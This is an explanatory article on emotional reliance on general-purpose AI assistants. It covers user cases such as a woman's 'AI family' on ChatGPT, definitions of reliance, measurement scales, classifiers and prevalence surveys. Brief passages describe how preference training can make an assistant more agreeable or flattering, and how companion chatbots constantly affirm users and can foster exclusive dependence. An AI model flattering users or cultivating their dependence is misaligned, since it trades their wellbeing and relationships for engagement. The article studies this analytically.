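# Emotional reliance on general-purpose AI assistants

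## Assistants and companion products

Emotional reliance on an AI assistant is a lasting dependence on it for comfort or closeness, which may harm the person's other relationships or daily life. Companies sell some chatbots, such as Replika, as friends or romantic partners, and most early research on attachment to chatbots was about these products. But people also confide in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer for writing, search and coding. Some users come to think of the assistant as a friend, and a few fall in love with it.

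Lonnie DiNello, a graduate student in Connecticut, had used ChatGPT for nothing more personal than editing her LinkedIn profile. One evening in December 2024, after months of depression, she dictated a message to the app about how alone she felt. According to The Boston Globe's *She was lonely and depressed. Her ‘beautiful little AI family’ changed everything* (2025), ChatGPT replied with a suggestion to contact friends, some small self-care practices and a few jokes. That night she and the chatbot chose the name River for it, and she thanked River for being her friend. Within a year she was talking every day with several ChatGPT characters, including three boyfriends and a small son.

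Social media posts about journaling with ChatGPT gave her the idea of confiding in it. The earlier LinkedIn edit presumably mattered only because it meant she already knew the app. It is hard to say whether the relationship was bad for her. A therapist who had treated her wrote that she had become calmer and more hopeful, and an old friend told the Globe that he worried about her less. But she also deleted her dating profile because she would rather spend the evening with her AI family.

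Some people start using a chatbot for practical or creative tasks and later come to rely on it emotionally. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) describes a man in Spain who first asked ChatGPT for medical advice after his son was diagnosed with a chronic condition, and later confided in it. For *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) interviewed thirteen people in close relationships with chatbots. Three of the relationships had grown out of job applications or advice about work, and four out of creative tasks such as writing and role-play. None of the thirteen reported setting out to find a romantic partner. The researchers chose these people because they already had such a relationship, so the interviews can't show how often using a chatbot for these tasks leads to one.

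### What a general-purpose assistant is

A general-purpose assistant is a chatbot that its provider offers for many tasks rather than mainly for companionship. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which practical guidance made up 28.8% of use, information seeking 24.4% and writing 23.9%. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. That share is small, but ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in autumn 2025, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

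The underlying program is a large language model, which developers turn into an assistant in roughly three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text, and each error leads to small adjustments in its billions of internal numbers. The resulting model can continue almost any text in a fitting style, whether a contract or a love letter, but it has no settled role and may follow a question with an answer or just more questions. In instruction tuning, the developer trains the model further on example requests paired with good responses, and it begins to answer the way a helpful assistant would. In preference training, people, or a model of people's judgments, compare several answers to the same request and pick the best one, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind of answer that tends to be picked.

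This process affects emotional reliance in two ways. The later stages don't erase what the model learned in the first, so a model trained on novels, advice columns and forum posts about breakups can write comforting prose even if nobody intended it to. Preference training also rewards the answers raters like, so if they prefer answers that are kind or agree with them, the assistant can become kinder or more agreeable without the developer ever stating that as a goal.

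### First person, memory, voice and personality

An assistant trained this way writes as "I". Lee and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, list first-person pronouns, back-and-forth exchange and simulated inner states among the features that lead people to treat a chatbot as a social partner. A conventional search engine, which returns a page of links, has very few of these features.

Memory was much weaker until recently. A language model's reply can draw only on text within its context window, which is limited in length. The New York Times' *She Is in Love With ChatGPT* (2025) profiles Ayrin, a nursing student who was spending more than 20 hours a week on the app with Leo, her ChatGPT boyfriend. The context window held about 30,000 words, so a conversation with Leo reached its limit after about a week. The next Leo kept the outline of the relationship but lost details, such as the hair color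 of a fictional blonde who became a brunette, according to the extract in FlowingData's *Falling in love with a chatbot*. Ayrin was distraught, and had to train each new version to act as Leo again.

Assistants now carry personal details from one conversation to the next. Typically the software saves notes about the user and adds them to the context window when a new conversation starts, while the model stays the same. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) count this kind of personalisation among the design choices that can increase attachment. Several of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed also keep their own records of their relationship with a companion in outside programs such as Google Docs, partly so that they can restore the companion if its manner changes.

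Users can dictate messages, as DiNello did from under a comforter with the lights off, and hear the replies in a synthetic voice.

Users can also adjust an assistant's personality. Most assistants accept custom instructions, which the user writes once and the software adds to every conversation, and some providers offer a menu of ready-made personalities. Even without these settings, each company's models have their own manner. Participants in Lee and colleagues' interviews described Claude as "nice" and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, as having a "frat-boy" demeanour. Some participants wrote their companion's traits into the custom instructions from the beginning. Others let a character emerge over weeks of conversation and wrote it down afterwards, and one woman's companion was Claude with no added persona. People can therefore become attached to an assistant without a personality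 menu, though a menu may make it easier.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers and companion chatbots, describes in its title what these features together provide. Instant replies supply the responsive present, memory supplies the shared past, and a name and a consistent manner supply the social other. None of this requires the system to have feelings. The paper is about products built for company, but general-purpose assistants now have nearly all of these features.

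### Companion products

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) defines AI companions as conversational systems designed for sustained social and emotional interaction. From here on, "companion product" means a chatbot sold mainly for friendship, romance or emotional company.

Replika is the standard example of a companion product. It appeared in November 2017, and its chief executive reported more than 30 million users in August 2024. Users name a character, design its avatar and choose its relationship to them, such as friend or romantic partner. They can talk to it in voice calls or use augmented reality to place it in their surroundings. Replika is designed around an ongoing relationship with one character, though users can have several. Character.AI offers a huge cast of characters, many written by other users, and people move between them as they like. Axios' *AI companions are filling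 the human connection gaps* reports that the company settled several lawsuits in January 2026 from families whose children had died by suicide or come to other harm after using the app. By December, a bankruptcy court was preparing to approve the sale of its consumer platform, according to SmarterArticles' *Real Grief for Simulated Friends* (2026).

The two kinds of product also charge for different things, though what users get for their money can overlap. Replika charges for the relationship, offering a "friend" in the free version and a "partner" or "spouse" to paying subscribers. OpenAI charges for better models and more use of them. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model behind DiNello's characters, with GPT-5, and users protested so loudly that the company restored the old model a day later for people on the $20-a-month plan. DiNello, who was willing to pay, cried with relief.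 Her ordinary subscription gave her roughly what Replika sells as a premium tier. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT that February, it said it had restored the model partly because some subscribers needed more time to move uses such as "creative ideation".

Whether a chatbot is labelled an assistant or a companion gives some indication of how its users relate to it. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users, all of whom spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot. The Replika users reported far more love for their chatbot, a gap of 1.3 standard deviations, and far more affective trust, which rests on feeling cared for. The two groups hardly differed in cognitive trust, which rests on competence and reliability. In follow-up interviews with fifteen users of each product, fourteen of the Replika users came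 mainly for companionship, and thirteen of the ChatGPT users mainly for productivity.

But about a third of those ChatGPT users also used it for emotional purposes, and about half of the Replika users also used theirs for practical help, such as with writing or practicing a foreign language. One woman kept two Replikas, a friend and a mentor, and consulted the mentor about her relationship with the friend. The participants were heavy users, some recruited from online groups devoted to the products, so the one-third figure shouldn't be applied to all ChatGPT users.

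Conversation logs show a similar mixture. In the data behind *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), participants treated ChatGPT as an advisor in 47.6% of their turns, as an assistant in 38.1% and as a companion in 14.2%. The companion share is several times the 1.9% in the larger analysis, probably because the samples differ and because the 14.2% measures how people treated the chatbot, while the 1.9% measures what they talked about.

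### ELIZA

People were confiding in chatbots long before anyone sold one as a companion. In January 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a description of ELIZA, a program he had written to study conversation between people and computers. ELIZA searched each typed sentence for keywords and applied a matching rule, which usually turned the user's statement into a question. If a user mentioned their mother, it might ask them to say more about their family. Weizenbaum modeled these replies on Rogerian psychotherapy, in which the therapist mostly reflects the client's own words, because a program could do this without any knowledge of the world.

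In SmarterArticles' retelling, colleagues who knew exactly how the program worked began to confide in it. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Weizenbaum was astonished, and in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* he warned that people who build such systems should show restraint.

The ELIZA episode is thin evidence because it involved only a handful of people in one office. ELIZA also imitated a therapist, which invited personal talk in a way that a spreadsheet or a search engine does not. Still, Weizenbaum built it for research, not counselling, and the episode counts against the assumptions that a chatbot has to be sophisticated before anyone will open up to it and that people who understand how it works won't be drawn in.

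### One model, two roles

Many companion apps run on the same kind of general-purpose language models as assistants. They differ in their final training, the instructions the company adds, the interface and the advertising. Users can make an assistant somewhat more like a companion with a paragraph of custom instructions, but this can also happen without any. A woman named Rae, whose story appeared in Eastern Eye, started by asking ChatGPT about diet and skincare after a divorce, and the conversations became a daily routine.

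To protect people who rely on chatbots emotionally, lawmakers might require regular reminders that the chatbot is a machine, or a set procedure for when a user mentions suicide. Because one model can serve as both office assistant and confidant, they would also need to decide what should determine which protections apply.

A rule based on the product label is easy to apply, but it would have covered a Replika user practising a foreign language and missed DiNello. It does have real advantages. Anyone can check the label before the first message, the company knows in advance what it has to build, and the many people who only want their code fixed don't have to click past warnings about loneliness.

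Shi and colleagues argue the opposite, that the scope of regulation should depend on what these systems do in practice, whatever their makers designed them for, because emotional support often begins in conversations about something else. Their example is a worker who asks for help with a tense email and ends up venting about a colleague. But this shift is visible only within the conversation, so a provider would have to monitor for it in order to act on it. That would mean sorting through messages like the one DiNello dictated, along with the far larger number that really are about email.

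## What emotional reliance means and how it is measured

A provider has to define emotional reliance before it can look for it in conversations. Researchers and companies use several overlapping terms for people's emotional interactions with chatbots, so they can easily use a finding about one as evidence about another.

Affective use, the broadest term, covers any use in which someone expresses feelings, seeks comfort or treats the system as a social partner. Even a one-line complaint about a boss in the middle of a spreadsheet question counts. Emotional support is narrower and covers only use in which the person wants comfort or help with a feeling. Someone who swears at a chatbot for breaking their code is expressing a feeling but isn't looking for support.

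With companionship, the person also treats the chatbot as a friend, partner or relative, and comes back for company even when nothing is wrong. Someone who asks ChatGPT for comfort once has received emotional support but not companionship.

Attachment is a bond with one particular partner. The idea comes from the British psychiatrist John Bowlby, who studied infants and their caregivers, and the psychologist Mary Ainsworth, who extended his theory. Psychologists usually look for four signs: the person tries to stay close to the partner, turns to them when distressed, explores more confidently because they are there, and suffers when separated from them. Attachment differs from companionship mainly in that the partner can't be replaced by another. Someone who happily chats with whichever chatbot is available has company but probably isn't attached to any of them.

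Emotional reliance involves lasting dependence, which may harm other relationships or daily life. Attachment doesn't imply this, since most people are attached to a parent or spouse and are better off for it. Julian De Freitas, who studies AI companions at Harvard Business School, similarly distinguishes secure from dysfunctional attachment to them, according to the Harvard D3 Institute. Reliance also seems possible without much attachment. For example, a person might be unable to calm down at night without a chatbot but not care which one they use.

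Problematic use means that a person's chatbot use is already harming them or is out of their control. For example, they sleep badly or neglect work because of the chatbot, or they repeatedly try and fail to cut down. Problematic use doesn't have to involve feelings for the chatbot. A student who can no longer write a paragraph without ChatGPT might qualify.

### OpenAI's working definition

OpenAI published a working definition of emotional reliance in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The company says it writes detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to describe sensitive conversations and the replies it does and doesn't want. Its taxonomy for emotional reliance separates healthy engagement from concerning patterns, such as a user who may have formed an "exclusive attachment to the model" at the expense of relationships with people, well-being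 or obligations.

This example is fairly demanding because it combines exclusivity with harm to other parts of the user's life. A person who needs ChatGPT every night to get to sleep, but still sees friends and goes to work, might not fit it. The words "such as" before the example leave room for other patterns. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), from the same day, describes the matching safety test more loosely, as covering "unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT", and doesn't explain what makes a dependence unhealthy.

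OpenAI's 2026 system cards keep the category and add rules about the model's behaviour. *GPT-5.6* (2026), from August, sets stricter thresholds on emotional reliance for users under 18 than for adults. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, states that the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. A reply can break that rule even if the user never becomes attached, so counting rule-breaking replies does not measure how many users are reliant.

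### Four test cases

In an example from Shi and colleagues, a worker vents about a colleague while getting help with a tense email. This is affective use, and it is also emotional support if the worker wants comfort along with the email. It isn't reliance, because it doesn't persist. If the same worker later started inventing emails to draft for the sake of the conversation, that would suggest reliance, but nobody could have predicted it from the first message.

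Someone with many friends who chats with an assistant for an hour every day is probably using it for companionship and may be attached to it, but the hour alone doesn't show whether they rely on it. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that similar amounts of use can go with casual enjoyment, some extra reassurance, or a central role in how a person manages distress. It would be more informative to know how the person reacts when the app is down for a day, since someone who is untroubled and phones a friend instead isn't relying on it for much.

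A housebound person with no other company is harder to classify. Suppose she is ill, has no family nearby and talks to ChatGPT every evening because nobody else is there. She has long depended on it for comfort. Her attachment may also be exclusive, which is half of OpenAI's example, but it is hard to say what it comes at the expense of if she would otherwise spend the evening alone. The possible harms are mostly in the future. The company might withdraw the model, or she might turn down a neighbour's offer to visit. It seems right to count her as emotionally reliant without calling her use problematic, so finding reliance is not by itself a reason to take the chatbot away.

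The last case is grief when a model changes. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, one user wrote "I lost my only friend overnight". *Emotional Reliance on AI* (Cheong, Chen and colleagues) quotes this line from a collection of such posts. Before the final retirement of GPT-4o in February 2026, another user wrote that most models can say "I love you" but only GPT-4o "made me feel it" (Fortune, 2026). A newer model was available for the same tasks, but these users didn't want it. That is about as clear a sign of attachment as a social media post can give, though some of the distress may have been ordinary anger at a product change. Users also complained that the newer model had more guardrails, including some meant to discourage this sort of relationship.

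Grief over losing an AI doesn't establish reliance, since people also grieve for friends they saw twice a year. Someone describing the AI as their "only friend" is probably more worrying. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial from October 2026, distinguishes the strength of an attachment from general dependence on AI and from an understandable response to loss. It proposes that the worrying sign is lasting trouble adapting to the loss of one particular AI relationship, with sustained distress or interference with daily life. On that view, how someone is doing two months later matters more than how much they cried on the day.

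### Questionnaires

Much of the research on emotional reliance uses questionnaires. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues tracked loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use in a four-week randomised experiment with 981 people.

Standard scales for loneliness and socialising don't mention chatbots. On the UCLA Loneliness Scale, people rate how often statements such as "I lack companionship" apply to them. On the Lubben Social Network Scale, they count their contacts, such as the friends they see or hear from at least once a month. Researchers have used both scales for decades, which makes results easier to compare. But a breakup or a move to a new city can also make someone lonelier, so researchers can't attribute a change in score to the chatbot without a comparison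 group. A count of contacts also doesn't show how much those contacts help the person.

Scales for attachment and emotional dependence are much newer. The October editorial describes the AI Attachment Scale, which Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed in five studies with 1,259 participants. Its fifteen items are grouped into emotional closeness (felt connection and comfort), social substitution (using AI in place of human contact), and "normative regard" (respect or moral consideration for the AI). Quite different people could therefore have high totals. The housebound woman would presumably score high on substitution because of her circumstances, and a philosopher who thinks AI systems may deserve moral consideration could score high on normative regard without feeling close to any of them.

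Problematic-use scales mostly borrow from addiction research. PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* describes a study whose scale included trying and failing to cut back on use. The study used separate questionnaires for the emotional bond with the AI and the tendency to see it as human. The second questionnaire included statements like "I think AI is alive". Separate measures are sensible because a person can know that an AI is a machine and still fail to cut back on using it.

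Many instruments don't separate emotional dependence from functional dependence or emotional attachment. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found that measures built on craving, withdrawal and tolerance may mix up emotional dependence with functional dependence, which is needing the tool to get things done. For example, a programmer with a deadline could report feeling anxious whenever ChatGPT is down without being emotionally dependent on it. The review also found measures that cover emotional attachment but no signs of dependence. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* combines items on loss of control and relapse with items on one-sided intimacy in a single score. According to the paper, this score is not a diagnosis or an estimate of how common the problem is.

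A scale for how intensively people use chatbots can also measure their feelings. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, adapted theirs from a scale for Facebook. Some items ask about habit, such as whether chatbots are part of one's daily routine, while others ask about pride in using them or being sorry if they were no longer available. Someone who has many friends and chats with a bot every day could score high without relying on it.

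All of these scales also depend on people knowing how they behave and being willing to admit it. This is one reason researchers have started to study the conversations themselves.

### Automatic classifiers

A classifier is a program that assigns labels to messages or whole conversations. Researchers now often use a language model for this. They give it a conversation and a description of each label, and it returns the label that fits best. It can label far more text than people could read, and it doesn't rely on anyone's memory.

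When emotional reliance is rare, even an accurate classifier can wrongly flag more users than it correctly flags. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If 150 of 100,000 users were emotionally reliant, a classifier that flagged 90% of them and only 1% of everyone else would flag 135 reliant users and about 1,000 others. Its recall, the share of reliant users it flags, would be 90%, but its precision, the share of flagged users who are reliant, would be only about 12%. Estimating the rate of reliance from the number of flags would give 1.1%, more than seven times the true figure.

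A stricter classifier would produce fewer false positives but miss more real cases. OpenAI accepts some false positives in order to find a useful share of the real cases. It also warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

The other difficulty is missing context. In a post about conversations involving self-harm or harm to others, OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be subtle, spread over many messages or buried in otherwise ordinary chats. Reliance is probably even harder to detect, because it is a pattern over weeks and part of it happens offline. A classifier that flags "you're the only one I talk to" can't determine whether the statement is true or whether the user is writing dialogue for a novel.

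Someone also has to decide which label is correct. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether replies in conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance were desirable, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Judging a reply is presumably easier than judging from a transcript whether a stranger is too dependent on a chatbot. OpenAI's published tests also score replies. On its emotional reliance test, which uses deliberately difficult conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from about 51% for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to about 98% for the October version, according to the addendum. This is a large improvement, but the test doesn't measure whether any user became less dependent.

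### What users report and what they type

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of identifying companionship. They surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. When participants had to pick a single main reason for using chatbots, 11.8% picked companionship. When they described their relationship with their most-used chatbot in their own words, 51.0% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". A smaller group of 237 people also donated their chat histories, 4,664 sessions in total. Language models summarised the sessions and sorted them by theme, and 92.9% of the donors had at least one companionship-oriented conversation.

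A person who uses Character.AI mostly for fun and sometimes confides in it can truthfully name entertainment as the main reason, so users who give that answer aren't necessarily hiding anything, even from themselves. Having at least one companionable conversation is also a very low threshold. The donors gave about twenty sessions each, so even if only one session in eight were companionable, and these were scattered at random, about 93% of donors would still have at least one. The actual share of companionable sessions was much higher, since emotional or social support came up in 80.3% of the sessions. Romantic or intimate role-play came up in 68.0%, and the researchers acknowledge that some of this may be storytelling rather than a relationship.

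The paper reports that 47.8% of people who didn't name companionship as their main purpose had at least one companion-like conversation, but this figure is probably a mistake or a share of some other group. Among all donors, the share is 92.9%. For both figures to be right, at least 86% of donors would have to have named companionship as their main purpose, compared with 11.8% of the full sample. The paper also reports that about 80% of those who came for entertainment had conversations involving emotional support.

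The choice of measure also affected the study's conclusions. People who named companionship as their main purpose reported lower well-being, and this association was stronger among those who used chatbots more intensively. When Zhang and colleagues instead identified companionship use from the descriptions or the chat logs, the association remained but no longer clearly varied with intensity.

Every participant was an adult user of Character.AI, a companion product people use to talk to characters. The study therefore can't show how often someone who opens ChatGPT for help with a spreadsheet ends up confiding in it. It also can't show that students underestimate their emotional engagement with AI, because it didn't specifically recruit students and never asked participants to estimate their engagement. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) nevertheless cites the 92.9% and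 11.8% figures as evidence of such underestimation.

For general-purpose assistants, too, asking about someone's main purpose probably misses their other purposes. Manoli and colleagues' interviews with ChatGPT users also suggest this.

### Attachment, addiction or neither

Researchers disagree about whether any of these instruments measures an addiction. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, argue against the idea of "ChatGPT addiction". By then researchers had produced at least four scales for it, modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. This method is somewhat circular. If researchers replace the drug with a chatbot in a list of addiction symptoms, some people will agree with the resulting statements, and the researchers can rank them by how strongly they agree, but a high rank doesn't show that a person has a disorder.

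Neither of the two main diagnostic manuals lists a disorder of chatbot use. The World Health Organization does recognise gaming disorder. A diagnosis requires impaired control over gaming, continued play despite harm, and serious damage to the person's life, normally over at least a year. A single survey can't establish that kind of history.

The evidence for attachment has a similar gap. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a scoping review from July 2026, found eight studies of psychological and emotional dependence on AI. Only three measured it as an emotional relationship. The other five used addiction frameworks, even though they were examining something closer to attachment. A questionnaire about craving and failed attempts to cut down can't show whether someone has a bond with the chatbot. In the studies that did measure the relationship, lonelier people tended to score higher,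 but a lonely person might equally be attached, bored or short of other people to talk to. The review concludes that the field is fragmented and needs clearer definitions, better scales made for AI, and longer studies.

Other researchers think the signs of addiction are already visible. Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* describes an analysis of 318 Reddit posts by teenagers, mostly about companion chatbots. The researchers looked for the six usual components of behavioural addiction and found evidence of them all: preoccupation, use to change one's mood, a need for increasing use, withdrawal, conflict with the rest of life, and relapse. Matt Namvarpour, the first author, said the pattern suggests "more than just frequent or enthusiastic use".

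The posts are good evidence that some teenagers want to stop and struggle to, which enthusiasm doesn't explain. They are weaker evidence of a distinct disorder, because teenagers who post about a problem already think they have one, and researchers who match posts to a ready-made list are fairly likely to find what's on it.

Those who explain reliance as attachment point to features that drugs and slot machines lack. De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects" because they answer at once, consistently affirm the user and carry little risk of rejection. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) compares conversations with chatbots to what relationship scientists know about close relationships, and finds some of the same features, including mutual influence and frequent, varied conversation over time. Cheong and colleagues cite earlier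 research in which some Replika users felt obliged to look after the chatbot, as if it had needs of its own. People don't usually feel they owe a slot machine anything, so addiction looks like a poor description of at least these users. But when Cheong and colleagues asked thirteen researchers at a 2025 workshop whether emotional reliance on AI is fundamentally different from earlier dependence on technology, slightly more said no than yes.

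The case that some users become attached to general-purpose assistants is stronger than the case that they develop a distinct addiction, mainly because of how people reacted to losing GPT-4o. The October editorial suggests testing this further by checking whether difficulty adapting to the loss of one particular AI relationship predicts lasting distress better than general dependence on AI does. Researchers could do this whenever a company retires a popular model, as long as they survey users beforehand.

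## How many people use assistants for emotional support

By February 2026, about one in ten American adults had used a chatbot for emotional support, or roughly one in five chatbot users. In the companies' logs, only a few percent of conversations are for emotional support, and signs of strong attachment are much rarer. The figures differ so widely mainly because they measure different things, such as shares of people and shares of conversations.

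### What the companies find in their logs

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) is the most recent large count. Anthropic took a random sample of a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered it for unique users, which left about 639,000. A classifier identified about 38,000 of these (6%) in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job.

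Of the 38,000 conversations, 26% were about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance. The relationship conversations were about 0.7% of all those Anthropic examined. These figures don't measure emotional support. Someone asking about credit card debt may be frightened and want comfort, but the personal finance category groups them with someone who only wants to know which card to pay off first.

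For *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), Anthropic searched about 4.5 million conversations from free and Pro accounts for those that people had started because of an emotional or psychological need. It counted interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, and romantic or sexual role-play, which together made up 2.9% of conversations. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%, and romantic or sexual role-play alone less than 0.1%. Most of the rest was interpersonal advice and coaching, some of it about job searches, so the share in which people wanted comfort was probably below 2.9%.

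OpenAI's September 2025 study found that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships or personal reflection, less than half the 4.2% about programming, according to Search Engine Journal. The following month, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened attachment. This is a far narrower category, which excludes messages such as a request for advice on apologising to a sister that would count towards the 1.9%.

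OpenAI published its first study of users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT in March 2025, according to The New York Times. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to search more than three million conversations for cues such as affectionate language or requests for support. All of these conversations took place in Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud. In a separate comparison of about 399,000 conversations, most of the cues appeared three to ten times as often in voice as in text. The study is therefore better evidence of who has emotional conversations than of how common they are across ChatGPT.

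In its June economic report, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Weekend conversations were less often about slide decks and business letters, and more often about emotional support, medical questions and investment advice.

There is also some evidence that this use is growing. *Bowling with ChatGPT* examined participants' own ChatGPT histories and found that the average participant treated the chatbot as a companion in 5.7% of turns in May 2024 and 9.1% by mid-2025. Companion conversations were short and fragmented at first, but by the end of the period they were about as long as other conversations.

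### What people tell surveys

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. Of these adults, 49% used chatbots and 10% used them for emotional support. Only 4% used them for companionship, according to The Next Web (2026). Among adults under 30, 66% used chatbots and one in five used them for emotional support or advice, which is about 30% of the chatbot users in that age group.

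Surveys that report shares of users give similar or somewhat higher figures. Shi and colleagues cite a nationally representative 2025 US survey by Stade and colleagues, in which around 25% of users had turned to AI for emotional support. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adult users of generative AI had sought emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, almost half had. The survey questions differ too much to infer a trend from these figures and the Pew figure.

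Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a May 2026 poll, has the broadest recent question. It classed 27% of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users", meaning they had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. One of these purposes was entertainment, and two thirds of the group had used AI for it. Rainie and Husser (2026), who ran the poll, screened 4,031 adults from an online panel to find 1,000 who qualified.

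The answers to the narrower questions are more useful. Of the 1,000, 32% had used a chatbot to discuss their feelings, 20% had used one when lonely and 9% had used one for romantic chat. Multiplying by 27% gives shares of all online adults of about 9% for feelings, 5% for loneliness and between 2% and 3% for romance. The first two are close to Pew's 10% for emotional support and 4% for companionship, which is reassuring because the two surveys used different panels and wording.

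The poll also shows which products these people use. In the past six months 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports similar findings from Britain. Researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute surveyed 2,028 adults whose make-up matched the census. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. General-purpose AI such as ChatGPT accounted for 68%, presumably of those users, and companion AI for 5%. All the participants had volunteered for a month of conversations with a chatbot, so they may have been more comfortable with AI than other British adults.

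Estimates for teenagers vary even more. Pew's survey of American teens found that 12% used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation (Silberling, 2026, *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support or advice*). The research institute RAND found that nearly one in five people aged 12 to 21 had sought guidance from a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, and that 63% of those had told nobody (Attack of the Fanboy, *A new study found 1 in 5 teenagers are turning to ChatGPT*). The children's media group Common Sense Media found that about one in three teens use chatbots for social interaction and relationships (cited in Gizmodo). Kirk and colleagues cite reports of "AI companionship" among as many as 70% of teens.

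These estimates can differ without any of them being wrong, because chatting to a bot for fun after school might count as companionship in one survey but not in another. Axios reports an especially large gap within one US-UK survey. Nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 had some experience of using chatbots for companionship, but under 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with an AI, and no other age group had a higher rate.

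*From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), a survey of 4,641 people in seven countries, found that adoption of AI for emotional support was most likely among people aged 25 to 44, married people, religious people and, above all, people of higher socioeconomic status. This suggests that users aren't mainly social outsiders, but it doesn't rule out a lonelier group among the heaviest users, because adoption includes anyone who has tried it.

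### Why 3% of conversations and 25% of users can both be true

The main estimates count different things and are shares of different totals. Shi and colleagues, for example, set a figure of 25% of users beside one of about 3% of all interactions.

| Source | Share of what | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | ChatGPT messages | Signs of heightened attachment | 0.03% |
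| OpenAI, October 2025 | Weekly ChatGPT users | Signs of heightened attachment | 0.15% |
| Search Engine Journal, on OpenAI's September 2025 study | ChatGPT messages | Relationships or personal reflection | 1.9% |
| Anthropic, June 2025 | Claude conversations | Personal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, role-play | 2.9% |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Claude conversations, filtered for unique users | Asking what to do in one's own life | 6% |
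| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | US adults | Emotional support | 10% |
| Shi and colleagues, citing a 2025 survey | US users of AI | Emotional support | About 25% |
| Elon University, May 2026 | US adults online | Any of seven purposes in six months, including entertainment | 27% |
| Kirk and colleagues, 2025 | UK adults | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% |

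Suppose 100 people each have 100 conversations with an assistant in a year, 10,000 in all. If 25 of them seek emotional support from it once a month, they account for 25% of the users, but their 300 emotional support conversations are only 3% of the total. Someone who saw only the 3% figure might conclude that hardly anyone uses assistants this way, and someone who saw only the 25% figure might think a quarter of users do so every night.

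The same two figures also fit a different pattern. Suppose that 20 of the 25 people do it twice a year, for a total of 40 conversations, and the other five do it every week, for a total of 260. Together that is again 300. A weekly count doesn't distinguish this pattern from the first, in which nobody does it more than once a month, because in both about six of the 100 people have such a conversation in a typical week. Researchers have to follow the same people over time to find out which pattern is closer to the truth.

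Estimates also depend on the period covered. In a single sample, Kirk and colleagues found that 4% of people used assistants for emotional support daily and 33% had done so at least once in the past year.

Counting messages usually gives a smaller share of emotional use than counting conversations. If a person writes thirty messages about a spreadsheet and one about how miserable the job is making her, about 3% of her messages are emotional. A classifier that labels whole conversations might count the entire conversation as emotional or none of it. One version of the classifiers that Phang and colleagues used marked a whole conversation if a single message qualified, which the researchers note produces more false positives in long conversations.

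### From a weekly share to a number of people

Among ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, a share of 0.15% is 1.2 million people. The headline *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* is based on the same calculation, because OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

The accuracy of the 1.2 million estimate depends on the classifier. False positives raise the estimate and missed cases lower it, and there's no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

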